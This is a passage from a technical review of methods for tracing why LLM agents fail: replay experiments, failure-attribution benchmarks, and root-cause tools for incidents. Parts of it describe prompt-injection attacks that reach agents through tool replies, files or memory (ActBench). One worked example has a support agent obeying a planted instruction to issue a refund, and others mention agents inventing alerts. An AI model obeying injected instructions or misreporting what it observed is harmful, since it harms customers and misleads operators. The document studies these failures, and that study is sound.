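Always naming the last step is right far more often on three groups of runs (67%, 88% and 96% of the time) in a benchmark that Naagarajan and Streif built from simulated airline and retail customer service. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites this range as a result about existing benchmarks, but it holds only for those three groups.

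The high figures come from a labelling convention. Most of these agents failed by giving up, often by handing the customer to a human. No single step had made the goal unreachable, so the label was put where the agent gave up, nearly always at the end. To find steps that did make the goal unreachable, Naagarajan and Streif checked after each change to the database whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step that made this impossible. On those, the best position rule did little better than random guessing.

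*Who&When Pro*, the 2026 successor to *Who&When*, gets its labels by fault injection. Its pipeline exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, injects an error at one step and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, the pipeline keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. The resulting 12,326 failures come from 26 benchmarks and cover 18 kinds of error. The injected error is therefore a known cause, but the official scoring accepts several answers for some runs, according to *DeFA* (2026), another diagnostic method.

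Injected errors can be too easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step. Two of the benchmark's text-based agent systems record the agent's reasoning, and the classifier used that reasoning to find the injected error in 100% and 95% of their runs. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 read whole transcripts from the first system, they found 58.8% and 57.2% of the errors, respectively.

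In that first system, injecting the error also left the later steps without reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels learned to rely on this pattern. Their scores were almost perfect but fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 dropped by at most 9 points.

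Mistakes that agents make by themselves are harder to recognize from wording than injected ones. In a second benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 66% of the injected errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones.

### A pattern that came from the test set

Correct labels can still suggest a false cause when they are added up. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) asked which channel delivers successful attacks on agents. They used ActBench, a collection of runs in which the attack arrives either in a service's reply or in local material, such as a file or the agent's stored memory.

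| | Service replies | Local material |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled tasks | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Attempted attacks | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Success rate | 57.9% | 56.5% |

Service replies delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks placed the attack there. Attacks in service replies succeeded at nearly the same rate as attacks placed elsewhere, so the 84.9% share is not a reason to distrust service replies more.

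Equal rates don't show that the channel is irrelevant either. Adjusted for attack type and harmful behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so either channel could still be considerably more dangerous. The tasks also differed in other ways, since agents failed 13.5% of the service tasks and 8.8% of the local ones even without an attack. A fairer test would deliver the same malicious text through each channel at the same point in the same run, then let the agent continue.

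### Redrawing one decision

Shah's software, also called Causal Agent Replay, makes changes of this kind. It treats a run as a causal model. At step k, the state consists of the agent's instructions, its tools and the messages so far. The language model then generates an action, partly at random. The environment returns a result, and the process repeats until the run ends with a scorable outcome.

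An intervention changes one of these items and reruns everything after it. The software can sample a new action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history, or switch to another model from that step on.

To look for the decisive step, the software keeps all actions before step k, redraws the action at k and lets the agent finish. It does this many times and calculates how far the rate of bad outcomes falls:

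$$\text{effect}_k = 1 - P(\text{bad} \mid do(\text{redraw } a_k))$$

The 1 is there because the recorded run did end badly. Suppose that the support agent, having read the planted instruction, decides to refund in half of all attempts. With 20 redraws per step, the results might look like this:

| Redrawn step | Bad outcomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
| Decide to refund | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
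| Issue the refund | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 20 of 20 | 0 |

Redrawing the look-up seems to help as much as redrawing the decision, but only because the agent then also makes the decision again. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which here is the decision.

Redrawing reveals a mistake only if the agent sometimes avoids it. If this agent obeyed the planted instruction on every attempt, every step would have a measured effect of zero, even though a refusal would have prevented the refund. Forcing the agent to refuse would expose the mistake, but somebody would first have to propose the refusal.

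Several steps can also cause a failure jointly. Suppose a wrong refund goes out only if the agent both misreads the policy and skips a final check, and that it makes each mistake 30% of the time on a redraw. If both mistakes are kept, failure is certain. If one is kept and the other redrawn, the failure rate is 30%, and if both are redrawn, it is 9%. Redrawing either step alone lowers the rate by 70 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 140 points, although redrawing both steps lowers the rate by only 91.

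The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, solves this by averaging over the order in which the mistakes are added:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.30) = 0.455$$

Each mistake gets half of the 0.91. Shah tested the software on a synthetic model with the same total. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about 0 to an irrelevant third step. All of the reported validation uses synthetic models with known answers, which is a sensible first check but doesn't show how well the method works on real agents.

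### Checking judges' labels by restarting the agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to real coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted an agent many times from different points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it succeeded from each point. In one run, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts to 0 in 32 at step 6. The agent had only searched for a file, but the search led it to the wrong part of the code.

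Four OpenAI models read the same transcripts to find the first mistake. They gave 188 answers, 26 of which were "no mistake". The success rate did not drop at 107 of the 162 steps they named (66%), and only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

The two thirds of named steps that showed no clear drop may still include harmful ones. Shen and colleagues usually compared about 16 restarts before the step with 16 after it, and with so few restarts, noise could easily hide a real drop of 10 points. The drop also measures an action against what the same agent does on average, so a mistake the agent makes nearly every time produces almost no drop.

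Asking for the single worst step is also a strict test. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and in simulated repeats even the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time.

The team also estimated how much a developer would gain by using this information to choose where to restart a run. Restarting at a point chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a judge labelled lowered it by 3 to 8 points. The comparison is biased toward the measurements because it assumes that a developer who has them never restarts a run that was going to succeed.

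### Replacing one action

Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether acting on it helps. Their benchmark, ReplayRCA, simulates the back office of an online retailer, where an agent compensates customers for late deliveries, handles product recalls and records damaged stock. A second model reads the task, the list of tools and the full transcript of a failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it has to name one step and one replacement action. The test then goes like this:

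1. Restore the simulation to its state just before that step, by executing all earlier actions again and checking that every result matches the recording exactly.
2. Execute the replacement and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent finish the task alone. Do this five times.
4. Repeat the procedure with the agent's original action in place of the replacement, also five times.

The score is the difference between the two success rates:

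$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

Here t is the chosen step, a′ the replacement and a_t the original action. Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second term is a control replay, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. It removes the successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second try, and these can be common. When Canale and Soulis restarted the agent at random steps with its original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Restarting the shop's new version unchanged would be the same kind of control.

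The diagnosing model can't give the agent advice. The software deletes free-text reasons from the replacement action and shortens other text, so the agent sees only the action's result.

In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it. The run failed because the email was missing or incomplete. Four of the diagnoses show how the scoring works:

| Diagnosing model | Step | Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original | Score |
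|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

GPT-6 Luna's replacement action succeeded 80% of the time and the original action 20%, so the replacement scored the difference, 60 points. Without the original action as a control, it would have scored 80.

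Five continuations of each kind are too few to settle a single case. Even if GPT-6 Luna's email made no difference, the five successes among those ten continuations would split at least this favourably about 10% of the time (26 of 252 possible splits). With ten continuations of each kind and the same success rates, that probability would be about 1%.

The full test used 62 failures. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three separate attempts and replaying its original action at the first step it couldn't undo succeeded at most once in five tries. Resampling the agent's own decisions would rarely fix such failures, so a diagnosing model has to find something better for the agent to do.

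Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, at 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models may still differ, because each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Settings also affect scores a lot. Haiku's score rose to 47.4 when it could reason for longer, and the other Claude models also ran below their highest setting.

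Always naming the last step is not an effective shortcut, since GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when it had to pick the last step of every run. Agreement with other readers also did not reliably predict repair. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth by repair. This is only weak evidence that the two abilities differ, because the differences in repair could be noise.

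### Effective repairs and original causes

A repair can fix a failed run without correcting the original mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or issue the right amount at step 40 would fix the run, and both count as correct diagnoses.

On Woodward's account, both steps are causes because changing either would have changed the outcome, but only step 5 is the root cause. A developer who learns only about step 40 might add a check on refund amounts, and the agent would still skip the policy in tasks without refunds.

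A good replacement can also contain work the agent was unlikely to do. If the diagnosing model calculates a complicated refund correctly and puts the amount in the action, a successful replay shows that the amount mattered, but not why the agent got it wrong. Canale and Soulis accept this and recommend adding root-cause labels for studies of why agents fail.

### Two sufficient faults

A failed repair is even easier to misread. Suppose an agent pays the wrong refund and also forgets to email the customer, and either mistake is enough to fail the task. Correcting only one still leaves the run a failure, so somebody who tests one repair at a time could conclude that neither mistake mattered. Each mistake hides the other's effect, as happened when the connection leak and another fault both contributed to a failure.

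Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built test cases of this kind in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*. One agent sends work to two others, and a fourth combines their answers. In 30 of the cases, the run succeeds only if two faulty messages are both repaired. Testing one repair at a time solved none of these. Testing every message and every pair solved all of them, but took an average of 56.3 replays per case across the 90 cases in the main comparison.

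Their own method got the same results with 25.3 replays. It uses the graph of who sent what to whom to discard messages that couldn't have reached the failure, and it tests repairing two messages together only if neither repair works alone. Calculating Shapley values exactly took 3,285 replays and still missed an important distinction, because it gives two messages equal credit whether both need repair or repairing either one is enough.

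These cases are much easier than a real investigation. Li and colleagues had planted the faults, so they had a correct version of each message ready to substitute. The method also needs a complete graph. When they hid 10% of the links, the share of cases it solved exactly fell from 100% to 55%. The method tests at most two messages at a time, and it skips pairs in which one message influenced the other.

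ReplayRCA allows only one replacement action, which may make some of its failures impossible to repair. Five of the 62 were not repaired by any model. The average score was 13.4 points on the 13 failures where the final state was wrong in at least three ways, compared with 42.9 overall. An early replacement can still prevent several later mistakes, because the agent redoes every decision after it.

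### Restored runs that differ from the original

Replay also assumes that the restored system is in the same state as before. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment. A fixed script replaced the agent, so no language model could add randomness. Tool calls failed at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%.

They restored five copies of each saved state, and the copies always behaved identically. But the copies differed from the run that had continued without being restored in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher rate. They would have differed about as often if the random failures in the two runs had been unrelated.

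The cause was the random number generator. A program draws its random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the original run was partway through it. The saved state didn't include that position, so every copy started the sequence again from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the script retried each failed call until it worked and its final grade never changed. An agent might change its plan after a failed call, and nobody has measured how much that would matter.

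Rerunning all the recorded actions from the same random starting point also reproduced the original state in all 24 cases. Canale and Soulis restore their simulation, which has no random failures, in a similar way. Shen and colleagues also rebuilt states by rerunning commands, but could do so for only 70 of 94 runs. They dropped the others, which printed values that changed each time, so their results may not apply to failures that depend on timing or chance.

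The language model also adds randomness, which developers often can't control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four comparable replies matched. On their own server, all 34 matched. Four replies are a tiny sample, but they show why exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. In that case, an investigator can compare success rates over many continuations, as ReplayRCA does, but can't reproduce a particular run.

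### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. It has two requirements:

- **Evidence from an intervention.** The investigator continues the agent from a restored state with the suspected item removed, replaced or attributed to another source, and repeats this unless the replay is exact. A cheaper method of diagnosis is acceptable if somebody has tested it on a representative set of runs that have such evidence, and has reported how often it errs.
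- **A measured replay accuracy.** The investigator reports how well restored runs with an unchanged history match the original. A claim about one particular path needs an exact match. A claim about probabilities needs success rates that agree within a margin chosen in advance.

They describe four ways an investigator can change a history: correct its errors, attribute the same words to somebody else, swap in harmless text of the same length, or insert an error. The second option separates a message's content from its apparent source. In one experiment they cite, models' rate of correcting a wrong claim rose by 23 to 93 points when the claim no longer appeared as their own thought.

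Editing an agent's transcript doesn't undo its actions. If the agent has already paid a refund, deleting the payment from the transcript removes the agent's record of it but doesn't return the money. Replaying the run from the edited transcript can show how that record affected later steps. To learn the refund's full effect, the investigator has to restart the run from a state before the payment.

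The proposal seems right for the strongest claims, and ReplayRCA comes close to meeting it because it checks restored results exactly and includes a control replay. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied the proposal in either of their two measurements. They have designed an experiment that would apply it but haven't run it.

The computation required will limit how often anyone follows it. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, about 55 of them to test the judges' labels. A simpler schedule with 147 continuations found the exact step of the largest drop in 16% of simulated repeats, down from 28%. Canale and Soulis used 6,258 continuations and 822 million input tokens for their whole study, including development and pilots. Their agents were small models, and they estimate a leading model would take 10 to 100 times as much computing power per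 intervention.

The environment can be a bigger obstacle to replaying a run than the computing power. An investigator can't send a real customer another payment with every replay. Shah therefore excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations that return reproducible results. Building realistic imitations of a company's payment, email and stock systems is a lot of work unless the company already has a test copy.

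Replay can also explain fewer failures when an agent rarely repeats a mistake. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, in 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks. Only three failures met their requirement that the agent fail at least two of three attempts. When they replayed the agent's original action in those three runs, the agent went on to succeed 60% to 80% of the time, so they excluded all three from the benchmark.

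## Agent designs that tie each causal claim to evidence

A team without a safe copy of its payment system can't replay a failure, so its agent has to work from the records. Several designs from 2026 restrict what an agent may claim from these records, some much more strictly than others.

### GSAR: scoring the claims in a report

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, describes a method from Oracle for checking an incident report before anyone acts on it. The report consists of single claims, each with an evidence type and references to the tool outputs behind it. A language model acts as judge and sorts the claims into four classes:

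- grounded, if the evidence supports the claim
- ungrounded, if nothing supports it
- contradicted, if the evidence conflicts with it
- complementary, if it adds a possibility that neither repeats nor conflicts with the other claims

Each evidence type has a weight. A claim that matches a tool's output counts 1, and a claim that a model inferred counts 0.6. The score is

$$S = \frac{W(G) + W(K)}{W(G) + W(U) + \rho\, W(X) + W(K)}$$

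where W adds up the weights in a class, and G, U, X and K are the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The penalty ρ is 0.5 by default. A report that scores at least 0.80 goes out. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the summary from the same evidence. Below 0.65, the agents investigate again, at most twice.

Kamelhar's worked example has five claims:

| Claim | Class | Weight |
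|---|---|---|
| Processor load on machine X reached 97% at 14:02 | Grounded | 1.00 |
| The request rate dropped at the same time | Grounded | 0.95 |
| This probably reflects a runaway background job | Ungrounded | 0.60 |
| A region-wide network problem is also plausible | Complementary | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | Contradicted by a later log | 0.60 |

$$S = \frac{1.95 + 0.85}{1.95 + 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.85} = \frac{2.80}{3.70} \approx 0.757$$

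A model therefore rewrites the summary, and should drop or soften the claims about the background job and the brief overload.

The formula handles refuted causes badly. If the judge finds a log showing that no background job was running, the claim about the job moves from ungrounded to contradicted, where it counts half as much, and the score rises to 2.80/3.40, or 0.82. The report would then go out unchanged, even though its own evidence rules out the cause it gives. Setting ρ to 1, the highest value allowed, would only make a refuted cause lower the score as much as an unsupported one. It would be safer to hold back any report whose main causal claim is ungrounded or contradicted, whatever the score.

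Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a collection of statements that people had checked against Wikipedia, rather than on incidents. In the harder version of the test, a model wrote short summaries that each had to include at least one confident claim the evidence didn't support. Of 1,000 summaries, 63% passed with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 12% with Claude Opus 4.7. Since every summary was supposed to contain an unsupported claim, a 63% pass rate looks far too high. In 50 summaries from an earlier run, scores based on GPT-5.4's labels had a slight negative correlation with Opus's ratings of how faithful the summaries were (−0.24, 95% interval −0.49 to 0.02).

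Compared with a rule that can only pass a report or restart the investigation, a rule that can also call for a rewrite replaced 283 to 455 repeat investigations per 1,000 summaries with rewrites. These figures count decisions, so they don't show how often a rewrite would have fixed the report.

### Explanations over Graphs: labels that can change

Unlike GSAR, which checks a finished report, Explanations over Graphs controls the investigation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The program keeps the dependency graph and decides which component to examine next. The model receives that component's records and its neighbours' current labels, then labels the component healthy, symptom, origin or undecided. It may choose "origin" only if it can cite a change in the component, such as a new configuration,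 that came before the incident and explains it.

When a label changes, the program passes the new label to the neighbours and has the model examine them again. If a label keeps flipping, the program sets it to undecided.

In one example, requests pass from a frontend to a gateway, a processor and a database. A flash sale raises traffic until the database runs out of memory, and an alert goes off at the gateway.

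| Step | Component | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway | Failed calls to the processor | Symptom of the processor |
| 2 | Processor | Timeouts on calls to the database | Symptom of the database |
| 3 | Database | Out-of-memory error | Origin |
| 4 | Database | 30% more requests than usual from the processor | Symptom of the processor |
| 5 | Processor | 25% more requests from the gateway | Symptom of the gateway |
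| 6 | Gateway | 20% more requests from the frontend | Symptom of the frontend |
| 7 | Frontend | Logs of the flash sale | Origin |

An agent that stopped at step 3 might have advised restarting the database, which would then have filled up again.

At step 4 the model is also given traffic figures that it lacked at step 3, so the revision doesn't come from the neighbours' labels alone. The evidence is still observational. If the database also had a memory leak, it might have failed even without the extra 30%. Jha and colleagues avoid interventions because acting on a wrong diagnosis is risky in a live system.

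Requiring the proposed cause to be a change helps keep the model from blaming a component that was only affected by the failure, but it can also rule out an omission, such as the failure to renew a security certificate.

They tested the design on 35 incidents from ITBench, an open benchmark of IT faults, with three runs per incident. The baseline was an agent that planned its own investigation and had more tools. These are F1 scores for naming the right component in most of the runs:

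| Model | Own plan | Explanations over Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 |

The paper's headline sevenfold gain is an average of the four models' ratios, and most of it comes from the two models with baselines below 10. Gemini 3 Flash, which had by far the best baseline, improved by about a quarter. Some of the low baselines may also reflect problems with the agent software, which failed completely with three other models.

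Most of the gain came from having a program direct the search. GPT-5.1 found 11.4% of the root-cause components when it planned its own search, 82.9% with the program but no label revision, and 88.6% with both the program and label revision. Revision helped the small GPT-OSS-20B most, raising the share it found from 40% to about 66%. When the models had only a description of the procedure in their prompt, GPT-5.1 found 2.9% and Gemini 3 Flash found none.

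### EviRCA: fixed code gathers the evidence

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) leaves even less to the language model. Ordinary code compares each measurement with its normal range for the day and looks for slow or failed calls and bursts of log messages. It records each finding on an "evidence card" with the component, the kind of resource, the start time, the supporting measurements and some possible reasons. The model picks the cause from these cards. It can look up supporting data but can't run code or open the raw files, so it has little opportunity to make up measurements.

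In one telecom case, the code produced six cards. Two databases had brief spikes soon after 04:00, two containers (isolated programs that share a machine with others) were slow, and two machines had high processor load. The system's overall health dropped at 04:19, so the model ruled out the database spikes as too early. One slow container had been using unusual amounts of processor time since 04:19, while another container on the same machine was normal. A fault in the whole machine should have affected both, so the model correctly blamed the slow container. The comparison is quite strong because two containers on one machine share many possible confounders.

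On OpenRCA's 335 cases, EviRCA solved 43.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus. OpenRCA's original agent solved about 13% with either model, and with DeepSeek it used 15 to 26 times as many tokens as EviRCA. That agent is a weak baseline, though, and RCAFlow came much closer to EviRCA, at 38.8% with the older DeepSeek-V3.

Without traces, EviRCA's accuracy on the telecom system fell by 45 percentage points. The models in the Waterloo study often did better without traces, but EviRCA condenses the traces into a few cards, much as Riddell had suggested.

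In over three quarters of the failed cases with a single fault, the faulty component appeared on the cards. The model's most common mistake was to choose a component further downstream that had a stronger anomaly. A diagnosis can therefore cite only real readings and still blame a component that was affected by the fault but didn't cause it.

### FORECAST: comparing failing and passing runs

If a test reproduces the failure, a program can compare failing runs with passing ones. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) presents FORECAST, which records details of each test run, such as which conditions held and which function called which. Where both kinds of run reach the same function, FORECAST picks the detail that best separates them and scores it. A score of 1 means the detail occurred in every failing run observed there and in no passing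 run. It then lists up to ten details in the order they occurred, joined by "LEADS TO", and adds the list to the bug report that a repair agent receives.

The example is a calculator program that adds when it should subtract. The failing tests are 2 − 3 and 2 × (1 − 1). One detail in the chain is that the multiplication called the subtraction code, which no passing run did. This useful clue scores 0.66. The only detail with a perfect score reflects that the left side of the multiplication is a plain number. This is true of 2 × (1 − 1) and false of the passing test (1 + 2) × 3, but it is unrelated to the bug.

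The median bug has only one failing test, so any detail peculiar to that test can easily get a perfect score of 1 by coincidence. At least one detail scored 1 in 91% of the bugs. Smytzek and colleagues state that they verified only that each detail distinguishes failing runs from passing ones. To show that one detail causes the next, they would have had to change the program's state during a run.

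They tested five repair agents on 300 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite. With FORECAST's chains, the share of bugs fixed rose from 48.5% to 70.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2% to 56.1% for Qwen3.5. To find out why, they varied what one of the agents received with Qwen3.5:

| Added to the bug report | Bugs fixed, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 |
| The chain for a different bug in the same project | 119 |
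| Only the code locations from the chain | 125 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 |
| The chain's details in random order | 150 |
| The chain with "THEN" instead of "LEADS TO" | 197 |
| The chain | 198 |
| The chain, plus the failing tests and their output | 234 |

Changing what the agent reads is an intervention, so these results show that the content and order of the chain caused the extra repairs. They don't show that the chain identifies the bug's cause. When the researchers inspected the chains for two samples of 50 fixed bugs, about half of the chains contained nothing near the fault. A repair agent can often use a vague lead because it can test a patch, but an engineer in the middle of an outage may not be able to do that. "THEN" worked about as well as "LEADS TO", so there is no good reason to keep "LEADS TO", which makes the stronger claim.

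### Predicting which inputs will fail

A correct prediction about a new case gives a suspected cause more support. A debugger can reproduce a failure, trace it to a suspected cause, predict which other inputs will fail if that cause is right, and run those inputs.

In the calculator example, the correct answers to both failing tests are zero or less. These tests alone therefore fit two explanations, that subtraction adds or that the program mishandles results of zero or less. The explanations make different predictions for new inputs:

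| Input | If subtraction adds | If the program mishandles results of zero or less |
|---|---|---|
| 5 − 2 | 7 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
| 0 × 4 | 0 (right) | A wrong answer |

When experiments are too risky, an agent can still make predictions about records it hasn't opened. If a leak used up the shop's database connections, the number in use should have climbed from 14:00 onward. A sudden jump at 14:07 would be evidence against a leak.

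*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a related check on 500 bugs. An agent writes a small test that reproduces the bug, then runs it with and without the patch. If the test passes both times, the patch gets no credit. A search guided by this check fixed 52.8% of the bugs, compared with 44.2% for independent retries that took about as many steps. Making eight attempts per bug fixed 46.8% and took about twice as many steps as the guided search. The guided search also varied where and how it edited the code, so the check may explain only part of the gain.

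Repeatedly asking the agent to audit its own patch worked worse than any of these, with 36.8% fixed. 78% to 85% of the audits led to no code changes.

A patch can be wrong even if the agent's test fails without it and passes with it. This can happen when the agent misunderstands the bug report and builds the same misunderstanding into both the test and the patch. Mohsin and colleagues therefore trained a model to write tests that reject deliberately faulty patches. Training raised the median number of assertions per test, the lines that compare a result with the expected one, from 0 to 11. On a fixed set of patches, the model's tests rejected 87% of the wrong ones, up from 70%, and accepted 80% of the correct ones, up from 68%.

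### Having a source and making a difference

Suppose the shop's 14:00 deployment was harmless and a rush of customers caused the errors at 14:07. An agent blames the deployment and cites the deployment record and the error log, both of which are real.

| Method | What it requires | What happens to the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GSAR | A judge finds evidence for the claim | It passes if the judge accepts the timing as support |
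| Explanations over Graphs | An earlier change in the component that explains the incident | It could pass, because the deployment is such a change |
| EviRCA | An unusual reading on the component | Slow replies from the checkout service would qualify |
| FORECAST | A detail that separates failing from passing runs | Anything that happens only under heavy load would qualify |
| Running with and without the change | The failure depends on the change | It fails, because the old version breaks under the same traffic |

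Only the last method tests whether the deployment made a difference, and it works only if both versions receive the same traffic. Checking that a claim has a source is still worthwhile because it is easy enough to do for every sentence of a report and catches invented alerts, which were common in the Waterloo study. But a causal claim can be false even when its sources are accurate.

### Two reports of one observation

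An agent that can't run such a test can look for corroboration, but a second piece of evidence may add little if it shares a source with the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the database is at fault in 10% of the shop's incidents. A monitor raises an alert in 90% of those incidents and in 10% of the others. After one alert, the probability that the database is at fault is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

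The effect of a second alert depends on where it comes from:

| Second alert | Chance of both alerts if the database is at fault | Chance of both if it isn't | Probability that the database is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a monitor whose errors are unrelated | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 90% |
| From a monitor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 64% |
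| A copy of the first alert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |

The claim that Claude took from its subagent's inventory at Anthropic was a copy of this kind. Adding more monitors doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same sensor. Suppose the sensor breaks and sets off every alert in 5% of the incidents where the database is healthy. The probability that the database is at fault then can't exceed 69%, however many monitors raise an alert.

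Two language models can also make the same mistakes. In the EviRCA tests, DeepSeek failed 188 of the 335 cases and Qwen failed 199. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed in about 112 cases, but both failed in 177. Some of this overlap was unavoidable because both models read the same cards, so any component missing from the cards was unavailable to both.

In the worst case, the two models would have given the same wrong answer in all 177 cases. They would then have agreed on 125 right answers and 177 wrong ones, so an answer they agreed on would have been right 41% of the time, slightly less often than DeepSeek alone. The counts Wang and colleagues published don't show how often the wrong answers matched. Where the wrong answers differed, the disagreement would at least have warned an engineer.

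Kamelhar avoids Dempster–Shafer theory, a standard way of combining evidence, partly because tool outputs from one investigation are not independent. But GSAR's score counts every grounded claim as new. Suppose the report in the worked example also stated that processor load was above 95% at 14:02. This only repeats the first claim, but it would raise the score to 3.80/4.70, or 0.81, and the report would pass. To avoid this, a program could use the references attached to each claim to merge claims that cite the same reading before it calculates the score.

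Explanations over Graphs could also create echoes, because its program sends a component's new label to every neighbour, including the one whose label prompted the change. In belief propagation, the statistical method that inspired it, a message to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour contributed, so that the neighbour's own evidence isn't counted again as confirmation. Echoes do no harm in the flash sale example, because the model checks a new traffic measurement each time before it blames a component further upstream.

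## Reporting uncertainty, finding no fault and asking questions

An agent asked for a cause will usually name one, but sometimes it shouldn't. There may be no fault, the evidence may fit several causes, the answer may depend on a test nobody has run, or a person may know something the records don't contain.

Suppose that at 08:52 an alarm for failed orders goes off at the shop, and the manager asks an agent what caused it. Depending on what the agent finds, a good answer could be any of these:

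| Situation | Good answer |
|---|---|
| No fault | Nothing is wrong with the shop. The alarm goes off when more than 2% of a minute's orders fail, and at 08:52 one order out of 31 failed because the customer's card had expired. From 08:30 to 09:00, 4 of 890 orders failed for any reason, which is the usual rate. No orders are still waiting for a reply. |
| Several possible causes | From 08:52 to 09:05, 12% of orders failed because replies from the card company came too late. Either the company or the shop's connection to it was slow. The logs contain only the total delay, so they fit both, and the trouble is over. The database replied at its normal speed throughout. Logging the connection time separately would settle the question next time. |
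| A test is needed | Orders are still failing because replies from the card company come too late. Either the company or the shop's connection to it is slow. A test payment over the backup connection takes two minutes and charges nobody. A fast reply would point to the usual connection, and a slow one to the card company. |
| A person has the missing fact | Orders are failing because the card company rejects the shop's access key, which somebody using the shared administrator account replaced at 08:51. Did anyone on the team do this? If so, putting the old key back should end the failures. If not, someone may have broken in, and the old key may not be safe to use. |

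The manager still learns something from all four answers. The second narrows the search to two causes. In the fourth, the agent explains the failures and asks only about the one thing it can't learn from the logs.

### Healthy systems

An agent has to check widely before it reports that nothing is wrong. The first answer above is based on a count of every failed order and a check for unfinished ones, whereas Claude's early report that a release at Anthropic was healthy relied on a search for one error name.

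Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, made agents decide whether anything had changed before they looked for a cause. They simulated a bouncing ball, a mass moving between two walls and a block on a slope. In each run, either nothing changed or one property, such as gravity or the ball's bounciness, jumped to a new value at an unknown moment. The agent received noisy measurements and had to name the property or answer "no parameter change". Each score below covers 150 runs:

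| Model | Low noise | Four times the noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29% | 30% |
| Random guessing | 19% | 19% |

These scores combine false alarms, missed changes and wrongly blamed properties, which the paper separates only in charts. An agent that never chooses "no parameter change" is wrong about every healthy system, but it can still score 80% if there are five equally common answers. Only GPT-5.5 and, at low noise, Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 80%.

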